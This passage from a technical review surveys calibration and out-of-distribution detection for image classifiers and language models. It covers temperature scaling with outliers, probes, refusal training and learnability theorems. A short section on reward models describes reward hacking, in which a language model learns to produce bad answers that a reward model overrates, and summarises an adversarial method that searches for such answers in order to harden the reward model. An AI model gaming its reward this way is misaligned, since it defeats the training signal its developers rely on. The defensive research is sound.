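| CameLyon (tissue slides) | 2 | Staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and frequency of disease |
| RETINA (diabetic eye disease) | 5 | Camera, patients and frequency of disease |
| EMBED (breast density) | 4 | Scanner |
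| iWildCam (wildlife) | 182 | Location and frequency of species |
| DomainNet (objects) | 345 | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings and other pictures |

They trained six network designs from scratch and also adapted large pre-trained models such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

Energy-based calibration had done very well in earlier tests, but it was the only method that used outliers. To find out whether its results came from the energy score or the outliers, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same outliers to temperature scaling and two other standard methods, and also ran energy-based calibration without outliers. The outliers were photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks.

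For single networks, the methods that used outliers gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. Temperature scaling with outliers was at least as good as energy-based calibration and gave the most consistent results. For networks trained from scratch, using outliers made a statistically significant difference, but the choice among the methods that used them did not. So the outliers seem to have mattered much more than the energy score.

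The texture images helped on both Living17 and medical scans, even though they are somewhat similar to Living17's colour photographs and very different from the scans. They therefore did not need to resemble the training data. By contrast, the benefit of outlier training often depends on the choice of outliers.

The best number of outliers varied by task, but a number equal to about 10% of the familiar calibration set was usually a good compromise between familiar and shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues used that share throughout. They chose it after comparing results on the shifted test images, so the method may look slightly better than it would in a new application.

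Density-aware calibration improved calibration considerably on the mammograms in EMBED, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on the tissue slides when combined with some other methods. The method's weights come from familiar data alone, so it may have the same problem as Li and Hoiem's novelty score.

On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that were better calibrated on shifted images tended to be worse calibrated on familiar ones. Methods that used outlier data sometimes had a substantially higher ECE on familiar images than methods that didn't.

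Pre-trained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction they used. Outliers helped these models too. Temperature scaling with outliers had the best average ECE over familiar and shifted images on six of the eight tasks.

### How lower confidence everywhere can help

Scaling with a single temperature treats unfamiliar inputs the same as familiar ones, because it divides the logits of every input by the same number. It can still improve calibration under distribution shift by making the network less confident overall.

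Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 4 on every input and is right on 95% of familiar images. Ordinary temperature scaling chooses T = 1.36, which gives a confidence of 0.95. Now add one outlier for every ten familiar images. The outliers also have a gap of 4, and their labels give each class a probability of 0.5. The average label for the predicted class is then

(10 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.5) / 11 = 0.91

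The loss is lowest when confidence equals this average, so the temperature rises to 1.74 and confidence falls to 0.91 on every input. If accuracy is 80% after a shift, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 to 11 points, but on familiar images it grows from 0 to 4 points. Calibration improves on shifted inputs even though the network in this example cannot distinguish outliers from familiar images.

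The amount of correction depends on the outliers in the calibration set, not on the shift in later data. Confidence stays at 0.91 even if the shift lowers accuracy to 60%, which leaves the network overconfident. If the shift is harmless and accuracy stays at 95%, the same confidence is too low.

The trade-off between familiar and shifted data fits this explanation, since a general fall in confidence would be expected to produce it. So do results from Roschewitz and colleagues, who also trained networks with label smoothing and a penalty on low entropy, both of which discourage high confidence. Without outliers or any later correction, these networks had the lowest ECE under shift of the training methods compared on seven of the eight tasks. Their calibration did not differ significantly from that of networks corrected with outliers.

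In 2020, Li and Hoiem similarly found that temperatures fitted on familiar images were too low for unfamiliar ones. Raising them further generally reduced the loss on unfamiliar images and did little harm on familiar ones.

This evidence is indirect. A direct test would raise the temperature by a fixed amount, without using outliers, and check whether calibration improved as much. Energy-based calibration varies the temperature between inputs, which may help even though the differences were not significant.

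Ensembles are an exception to the benefit of outliers. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks at a time, which improved calibration under shift. Adding outliers to the calibration set often made the ensembles' calibration worse on shifted images, including the tissue slides, mammograms and eye scans, and harmed it even more on familiar images. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the outliers probably made the ensembles underconfident, as mixup did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

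Order also matters for ensembles. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling the average was better on familiar data in most cases. For the best overall results, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend adapting pre-trained models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each one and then averaging them, without using outlier data.

### When a correction raises confidence

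As with mixup, ordinary temperature scaling can do harm if a network is underconfident on familiar data, because it then raises confidence on shifted inputs too.

Hekler and colleagues found that corrections fitted on familiar ImageNet photographs could be worse than no correction under severe shift. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. More complex methods also raised it at these levels. For ConvNeXt, corrections improved calibration on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool an older network. Corrections worsened EVA's calibration on both sets.

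Without correction, the ECE of the newer models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on familiar photographs, while that of three older models was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The newer models were initially underconfident, and the shift partly cancelled this by raising confidence relative to accuracy. Temperature scaling on familiar data removes the underconfidence that offset the effect of the shift.

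Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 2, so its confidence is 0.88, but it is right on 95% of familiar images. Temperature scaling raises the confidence to 0.95. If accuracy then drops to 85% and the logits stay the same, confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points with the correction and 3 without it. Adding one outlier for every ten familiar images would hold the confidence at 0.91 and limit the excess to 6 points, but Hekler and colleagues did not test this.

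Even after a harmful correction, the newer models had a lower ECE under severe shift than the older ones, so these results do not mean that the older models are safer. The pattern also depends on the training data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to skin images and corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with the number of mistakes for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. If a network is underconfident on ImageNet, a hospital therefore cannot assume that its own similar network is underconfident too.

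### Using labels from the new data

A system can correct its probabilities more accurately if someone labels examples of the inputs it now receives. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, train a small network that takes the classifier's logits and outputs probabilities for the K known classes plus an extra class, "misclassified". Let q be its probability for the class that the classifier predicted and r its probability for the extra class. One of their two formulas for the corrected confidence is

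confidence = √(q × (1 − r))

If q is 0.04 and r is 0.91, the confidence is 0.06. This is below 0.1, the lowest confidence a softmax over ten classes can give, so the extra class allows a more suitable value for outliers.

The table shows the ECE for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Shao and colleagues fitted temperature scaling and the extra-class method on 30,000 labelled images of the same kind as those in each test. The last column shows a simpler version, which trains on mildly altered images and then adapts to each new test with about 520 labelled images.

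| Test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Extra class | Extra class, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly altered | 16.8% | 4.4% | 2.3% | – |
| Strongly altered | 29.1% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| About 30% from CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

One temperature fitted on labelled examples worked well when all the images had undergone similar changes. It did much worse on a mixture of familiar images and outliers, because the two groups needed different corrections. Because the labelled examples matched the new inputs, these results do not show how the method would handle a later, unexpected shift.

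The labels can also improve the classifier itself. Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*, combine the Trust Score of Jiang and colleagues with data augmentation in a repeated loop:

1. Compress each new image with an autoencoder and compute its Trust Score.
2. Select predictions with a confidence between 0.65 and 0.95 but a Trust Score below 1.
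3. Ask a person to label some of the selected images.
4. Make slanted copies of these images and add them to the training data.
5. Retrain the classifier, starting from its current weights.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues tested the loop on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with four kinds of corruption. They added 15 labels in each of 20 rounds, 300 in total. Accuracy rose more than when a person labelled 15 random images per round. But the random method did not include the slanted copies, so the experiment cannot show whether the Trust Score or the augmentation caused the difference.

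The selection rule also treats every prediction with a confidence above 0.95 as trustworthy, so it excludes the most confident errors, including those on remote inputs.

The researchers used the NetTrustScore, which rewards high confidence in correct predictions and low confidence in wrong ones, and did not report the ECE. In the simplest form of the score, a correct prediction with confidence c scores c and a wrong one scores 1 − c. A model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.68 if it always reports 0.8, and 0.80 if it always reports 1. The score can therefore rise when a model becomes more overconfident, so the higher scores in this experiment are not evidence of better calibration.

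## Do these remedies work for language models?

Versions of both remedies can improve a language model's confidence estimates on questions similar to those used to set them up, but the gains often shrink or disappear on less similar questions. In a 2026 study of more than 2,000 scores trained to judge a model's answers, the model's own token probabilities were almost always a better guide than those scores to short answers on new datasets.

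### What confidence means for a written answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its confidence in an answer can mean several things:

- the probability of the answer's tokens
- the share of repeated answers that agree
- a percentage that the model states when asked
- the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct

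On a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single token such as "B", so the probabilities of the options work like a classifier's softmax outputs. Open-ended answers are harder because the same answer can have many wordings. If a model gives "the United States" a probability of 0.4, "the USA" 0.3 and "America" 0.2, the probabilities for the country add up to 0.9, but no single wording exceeds 0.4. Probability also falls with length, so an answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of only 0.35.

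Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested open models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones well, and the ranking improved with better models. On open-ended versions of the same questions, the average token probability generally did not predict whether the answer was right. Asking the models for a percentage or a true-or-false verdict gave poorly calibrated confidence, and the calibration did not improve as the models became more accurate.

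It is also hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar to a language model, because its training data are vast and developers disclose little about them. Researchers therefore usually test only whether a method for measuring confidence still works on questions unlike those they fitted it on. In these tests, a new subject or question format is similar to a shifted input. A question with no answer is similar to an outlier, because every answer except a refusal is wrong.

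### Rewording the question

Data augmentation can be applied when a question arrives instead of during training, so the model's weights do not change. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Data Augmentation on Confidence Estimation for LLMs*, make five altered copies of each question and have the model answer all of them. The most common answer is the prediction, and the share of copies that produced it is the confidence. If the answers to a maths problem are 12, 12, 15, 12 and 12, the confidence in 12 is 0.8.

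The baseline asks the original question five times and relies on the randomness of the model's output to produce different answers. An overconfident model may give the same wrong answer every time, and altering the question makes this less likely.

The table shows the ECE in per cent, averaged over Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three small models from 2024. StrategyQA tests common sense, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

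| Alteration | StrategyQA | Professional law | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, question repeated | 25.8 | 38.2 | 11.5 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 23.3 | 35.4 | 6.2 |
| Delete random words | 19.2 | 34.6 | 9.9 |
| Random combination of alterations | 21.2 | 32.3 | 6.6 |
| Translate into French and back | 24.8 | 43.1 | 7.5 |
| Paraphrase with a language model | 36.1 | 46.7 | 58.3 |

Wang and colleagues state that synonym replacement reduced the average ECE on GSM8K from 11.50% to 5.97%, although the values they list for the three models average 6.2%. They conclude that the copies should vary as much as possible without changing the meaning. Paraphrasing did badly on all three datasets, perhaps because the language model changed details that affected the answer. The comparison is not entirely fair because they also switched off the randomness in the model's answers when they tested paraphrasing.

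Even the best alterations left large errors on StrategyQA and law. With random combinations, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on StrategyQA and from 0.84 to 0.72 on law. Wang and colleagues do not report confidence in correct answers or an AUROC, so rewording may reduce agreement on all questions without making wrong answers easier to identify.

The method also needs some tuning. For the random combinations, the researchers chose the number and strength of the alterations using questions from the same dataset as the test. They then tried the settings chosen on one dataset on the others. The transferred settings worked fairly well on StrategyQA and law, where the ECE stayed below that of repeating the question. On GSM8K, they could make the ECE worse than repetition did. Gemma-2's ECE there was 6.1% with settings chosen on GSM8K, 9.4% with repetition, and 32.7% with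 settings chosen on law. A user who does not know what kind of question to expect therefore cannot count on the improvement in the table.

### Training on questions that have no answer

A close counterpart to outlier training in language models is training on unanswerable questions with refusal as the correct response. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) studied models after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers. These models refused very few unanswerable questions, often only about 1%. When unanswerable synthetic maths problems made up 10% of the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable problems written by people rose from 1% to 81%. The paper also reports that refusal carried over to subjects other than maths, with little loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

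In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model had apparently learned to refuse only when the prompt mentioned refusing. The researchers recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation.

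A higher refusal rate can also come from a general reluctance to answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions rested on false premises, and others had invented concepts in place of real nouns. A model that refused everything would catch every unanswerable question, but half of its refusals would be mistakes. A training method called Recall Rewrite led the model to refuse a much larger share of the unanswerable questions than the other methods, but it also produced the most refusals in a separate test of factual accuracy.

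As in outlier training, the altered questions should not be recognisable by superficial signs. *Semantic Flip* (2026) proposes a way to achieve this for robots that answer questions about what they have seen. It takes an answerable question and the matching visual memory, and changes only one of them. The new question might be about an object that is not in the memory, or the object in the original question might be removed from the memory. A separate module trains on these pairs to detect when the memory does not support an answer. Because the question and the memory can each look normal on their own, the module has to compare them.

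Refusal is a yes-or-no decision and does not give a probability. Some developers instead train models to state their confidence as a percentage and reward good calibration. This is difficult if a model nearly always states high confidence, because it rarely produces the lower values that the rewards should encourage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a training stage before the rewards, with examples spread across the whole range of confidence. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it does not train on the text of those answers, so it does not learn to imitate the mistakes.

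### A calibrator trained on artificial mistakes

Augmentation can also produce training data for a calibrator, a small network that corrects another model's confidence. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents a calibrator called CalibFormer for in-context learning, in which a language model uses labelled examples in the prompt to classify a new input, without changing its weights.

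CalibFormer checks how well the language model predicts the labels of the examples in its prompt. For each example, it receives the model's two highest probabilities and information about how well the model did on the previous example. It then estimates the probability that the prediction for the new input is right. If the model gave its answer a probability of 0.95 on every example but got only 60% of them right, the estimate should be much closer to 0.6.

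The three language models used to train CalibFormer were overconfident in similar ways, so Dhar and colleagues created other patterns artificially, in two ways:

- They divided the model's logits by a random temperature, which lowered its confidence.
- They replaced the true labels with labels drawn at random from an adjusted version of the model's own probabilities.

The random labels let the researchers control how overconfident the model appears. Suppose the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9. If the label is "toxic" 90% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated. If the researchers flatten the probabilities before drawing the labels, so that "toxic" has only 0.6, the model is right 60% of the time and looks overconfident by 30 percentage points.

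CalibFormer was tested on eight tasks and four language models that were not used to train it. The table gives the average smoothed ECE, in per cent, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Temperature scaling was also fitted on those examples, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

| Language model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
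| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Augmentation contributed little to this improvement. Averaged over the three open models and a range of prompt lengths, the error was 18.1% without correction, 5.7% with a CalibFormer trained without augmentation, and 5.4% with the full method. The difference between the two CalibFormer versions came mainly from Qwen3.5-9B, which was already fairly well calibrated. This makes sense because the artificial data include well-calibrated cases that the calibrator should leave alone.

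Most of the benefit comes from the labelled examples in the prompt, which show how the language model performs on the new task. The test inputs came from the same datasets as those examples, so the results do not show how well the method works when a user's input is unlike the examples. The method also works only for classification.

Giving CalibFormer a numerical representation of each input's text as extra information raised the error from 5.4% to 8.5%. The calibrator seems to have memorised details of its training tasks that did not apply to new ones.

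### Training a model to predict correct answers

A trust score for a language model often comes from a second model that learns to predict whether an answer is right, much as ConfidNet does for image classifiers. This second model may use the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A small network trained on hidden states is called a probe.

An early version is P(IK), short for the probability that "I know". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. After training only on trivia questions, the models were fairly good at ranking questions from other tasks by how likely they were to know the answer, but the probabilities were often badly calibrated and mostly too low. Training on more varied tasks improved ranking and calibration,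 although the models became overconfident.

Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the last layer with a method that also adjusts the language model. The adjustment uses LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights. They trained on answers that another model had graded as right or wrong. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and 20,000 were only slightly better.

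The adjusted models generalized well to new kinds of questions. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science. They also worked on open-ended questions after training on multiple-choice ones, whereas the probe did not. They gave lower confidence on unanswerable questions than an untrained model did.

To find out what the predictors had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced each answer in the training data with a wrong one but kept the original right-or-wrong labels. A predictor trained on this data could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It did about as well as the probe, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Part of a trust score's success may therefore come from recognising difficult topics, which is less likely to help on topics missing from its training data.

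A separate model can predict whether a language model will answer correctly. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's 78.2%, so access to its own internal workings gave Llama3-70B no clear advantage.

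Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of eight language models. This predictor also worked for models it had not seen. For the larger Qwen3-32B, it gave an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for that model's own confidence. It transferred less well to new datasets. It ranked answers on a new dataset better than a predictor trained on that dataset, but needed 5% of the new data to match that predictor's calibration. As with P(IK), the ranking carried over better than the probabilities.

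### How far do probes carry over?

Some probes work well on new datasets of a similar kind. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on a model's hidden states after it had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. In three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and were more accurate than the percentages the models stated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes carried over reasonably well within a domain, but not consistently from factual questions to maths.

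Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured this decline by training probes on sets of 1,800 examples that were increasingly unlike the test questions. They measured how well each probe ranked answers by quality using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random.

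The table shows results for short answers by Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of questions. Token probability is the probability of the whole answer and needs no training.

| Score | Trained on the same dataset | Several other datasets, including questions | One other set of questions | Several sets of summaries | One set of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
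| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Density-based probe | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Density-based probe with token probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe was better than token probability on familiar data but worse in all four tests on new data. The choice of layer made a modest difference on familiar data and a large one on new data, so testing only on familiar data would have hidden most of the problem. More complicated probe designs did not help much.

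Probes trained on the new datasets could rank their answers, so the hidden states still contained useful information about those datasets. But the relationship between the hidden states and correctness had changed. A pattern that indicates a wrong answer in one dataset may indicate something else in another.

Hybrid Back-Off, the researchers' own method, relies on the middle-layer probe for familiar inputs and shifts towards token probability as the Mahalanobis distance from the training data grows. Density-aware calibration similarly uses distance to adjust the temperature. In the three hardest tests, Hybrid Back-Off only matched token probability, so its advantage there came from no longer using the probe. It also ranks each answer against the rest of the test set, so it can't score answers one at a time without changes.

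This does not solve the problem for long answers, where token probability scored −0.01, no better than guessing. The middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 on new data, where Hybrid Back-Off scored −0.01 to 0.03. These figures depend partly on how the researchers measured correctness. When a language model judged the answers instead of the usual automatic measure, the probe scored 0.33 on familiar data and 0.08 to 0.14 on new data.

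Cencerrado and colleagues' findings do not necessarily conflict with these results. Their probes predict success before the model answers, so the probability of the finished answer is not yet available for comparison. They also tested transfer between sets of knowledge questions, which is a smaller change than moving from summaries to questions. Stacey and colleagues ran their main tests on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters and left out much larger ones, which may behave differently.

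### Keeping the uncertainty of an early model

Fine-tuning can cause overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration was best early in training and then worsened, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from it. It uses neither augmentation nor a separate trust score, so it is a useful comparison for both.

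EUA-Cal adds two penalties to the usual loss. One compares the final model's probabilities with those of the early model. The other compares them with probabilities based on how close an example's early features are to the average features of each class. Together they act like label smoothing with a different amount for each example. Suppose each penalty has a weight of 0.2, and the correct answer gets 0.7 from the early model and 0.6 from the class averages. The loss is then lowest when the final model gives that answer

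(1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 1.4 = 0.90

If the early model and the class averages both give the correct answer nearly 1, the target also stays near 1.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets. The table shows the ECE in per cent. IB-EDL is a form of evidential deep learning adapted to language models.

| Training | ARC-Easy (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
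|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 3.8 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Mixup | 6.2 | 17.9 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| IB-EDL | 2.5 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Mixup helped only slightly on the new questions. EUA-Cal roughly halved the ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, though accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.8% to 77.6%. The comparison does not include temperature scaling, which might have produced part of the improvement.

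Confidence still did not fall far enough. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence is roughly the accuracy plus the ECE. On that assumption, confidence with ordinary training fell only from about 99% on ARC-Easy to 97% on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy fell from 93% to 72%. With EUA-Cal, confidence fell from about 94% to 86%, which is less than half as much as the fall in accuracy from 93% to 73%.

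### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of bad answer, the language model can learn to produce it, which is called reward hacking. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore especially harmful in a reward model, because training steers the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates.

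*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this search to improve the reward model. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to find low-quality answers that are unlike the reward model's training data but still get high scores. It then adds these answers to that training data. ACET and TrustGAN do something similar for image classifiers.

The search found weaknesses even in large reward models such as Nemotron 340B. Bukharin and colleagues report that training on the answers from the search reduced reward hacking and made language model training more stable and effective.

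This supports using augmented data to correct scores that are too high, but it does not show that the resulting scores are calibrated. A reward model that learns to give unusual answers lower scores might also underrate the good ones among them.

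## What can be guaranteed about confidence on unfamiliar inputs?

A guarantee is a mathematical proof that covers every input of a certain kind, whereas experiments cover only the inputs that researchers tested. Some methods provably give low confidence extremely far from the training data, and others do so in a small region around a given outlier. But no method can learn to detect every kind of outlier from familiar data alone, and the existing guarantees are weakest for outliers that resemble the known classes.

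### Why no detector works for every kind of outlier

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 conference paper on what a detector can learn from familiar data. In their setting, the detector must put each familiar input into the right class and label every outlier "unknown". A share α of the test inputs are outliers, but α is not given and the training data contain no outliers. Detection is learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate as the amount of familiar data grows, whichever outliers later appear.

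A simple example shows how this can fail. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits, one in ten of which is a zero, and half of the test inputs are outliers. The outliers could be letter Os that look exactly like zeros, or they could be photographs of shoes. If the detector handles everything except ovals correctly, its error rates are:

| Answer to an oval | Outliers are letter Os | Outliers are shoes |
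|---|---|---|
| Accept it as a zero | 50% | 0% |
| Reject it as unknown | 5% | 5% |

The detector should reject ovals if the outliers are Os and accept them if the outliers are shoes. But the training data are the same in both cases, so the detector must treat ovals the same way. More digits would not help, because they contain no information about the outliers. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. Even the best compromise, rejecting 90% of ovals, leaves the error rate 4.5 percentage points above the lowest possible in both cases.

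The best answer also depends on how common outliers are. If only 1% of test inputs are Os, 9.9% are real zeros, so it is better to accept ovals. Fang and colleagues prove that, for one source of familiar data and one source of outliers mixed in unknown proportions, detection is learnable if and only if the following holds for every α from 0 up to 1:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

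Here h is a detector, and R_in(h), R_out(h) and R_α(h) are its error rates on familiar inputs, outliers and the mixture, respectively. Each minimum is over all the detectors the training method can choose. The equation holds if one detector is best for both familiar inputs and outliers.

In the example with Os, a detector that accepts ovals can avoid all errors on digits, and one that rejects ovals can avoid all errors on outliers, so the right side of the equation is 0. But no detector can do both, so the left side is 0.05 when half of the inputs are outliers. Because the two sides differ, detection is not learnable.

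Outlier detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar inputs and outliers never overlap. Suppose the training data are 1,000 different numbers between 0 and 1. Familiar inputs might cover the whole interval, or they might come from a billion fixed values, with outliers at other values. A sample of 1,000 would look much the same either way, but a new number between two training examples would be familiar in the first case and could be an outlier in the second. A larger sample could distinguish these two cases, but with enough additional fixed values, they would again look much the same.

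Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so measuring only the ranking does not avoid the problem. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

### When detection can be learned

Detection becomes possible if something limits the outliers that can appear. Fang and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible sources of familiar data and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each source, a single detector must be nearly the best both for the familiar inputs and for every kind of outlier that might accompany them.

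Detection is also learnable, with a large enough network, if familiar inputs and outliers never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but this has little practical value because there are about 10^1888 possible grey images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. With a single known class, the detector must also be flexible enough to divide the inputs in almost any possible way. The theorem doesn't show that a network can learn to detect outliers from a few thousand examples.

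A more useful condition is a gap between familiar inputs and outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) compared several such conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that it is not enough for the two groups to be separate, even if the detector can take any form and the number of examples it needs can vary between problems. But detection is learnable if every outlier is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar input.

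Their procedure accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier, given the examples seen so far. With a gap of τ, this means accepting inputs within τ of a training example. The procedure never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training data grow. Fang and colleagues similarly show that a nearest-neighbour detector works with enough data, given such a gap and some further conditions.

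If the familiar data have a limited spread, one can say in advance how many examples are enough, but the number can be huge. Suppose familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the detector needs a training example in every small cube with sides of length 0.1. That takes at least 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten.

The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Feature overlap therefore rules out this gap for detectors that use a network's final features.

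Garov and Chaudhuri found that detection is learnable even without the gap, if familiar inputs and outliers do not overlap and the probability density of either group changes gradually. This rules out the example with a billion fixed values. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

### Low confidence far from the training data

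Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to almost all ReLU networks, so guaranteeing low confidence far from the training data requires a change to the network's design. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, did this by adding two density models, one for familiar data and one for outliers. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), calculates the probability of class k as

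p(k) = w × p_net(k) + (1 − w) / K

w = p_in / (p_in + p_out)

Here p_net(k) is the network's own softmax probability, and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar data and outliers at the input. The predicted class stays the same, but every class gets a probability of about 1/K where the outlier density is much higher. Where the familiar density is much higher, w is close to 1 and the network's probability hardly changes.

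Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves. During training, one model is fitted to familiar images and the other to a large collection of web images. The guarantee requires every bell curve in the web-image model to be wider than every one in the familiar-image model. The familiar-image density then falls faster with distance, so w approaches zero.

Suppose there is one input feature, and CCU models familiar data and outliers each with a single bell curve centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. If the network always gives one of ten classes a probability of 1, CCU lowers this to 0.92 at the centre, 0.62 at a distance of 2 and 0.103 at 4.

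Meinke and Hein prove that confidence approaches 1/K as the distance from the training data grows, and they give a formula for the distance at which it comes within any chosen margin of that value. They also derive an upper limit on confidence throughout a region around any given input, but this limit is useful only if w is small there.

CCU loses little accuracy on familiar data. Its error rate was 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training, and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3%. CCU detected outliers much better than ordinary training did but often slightly worse than Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 87.3% with ordinary training, 94.2% with CCU and 95.3% with Outlier Exposure.

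Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoid density models by changing the output layer. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for outliers with the logit

w_1 h_1² + … + w_d h_d² + b

where h_1 to h_d are the network's final features, the weights w_1 to w_d are all positive, and b is a constant. The known classes have ordinary logits, which depend on the features themselves and not their squares, so the logit of the extra class grows faster.

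Suppose the network has one feature, h. The leading known class has a logit of 3h, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1h². At h = 10, the logits are 30 and 10, so the known class gets nearly all the probability. At h = 50, they are 150 and 250, so the extra class does.

Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of a known class never approaches 1 as an input moves away along a ray. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition on the weights, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. Unlike Meinke and Hein's theorem, these results don't give the distance at which this happens.

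### Why this says little about near outliers

A guarantee about confidence that holds only far from the training data may never apply to a photograph of an unknown animal, because the photograph's pixel values are in the same range as those of familiar photographs.

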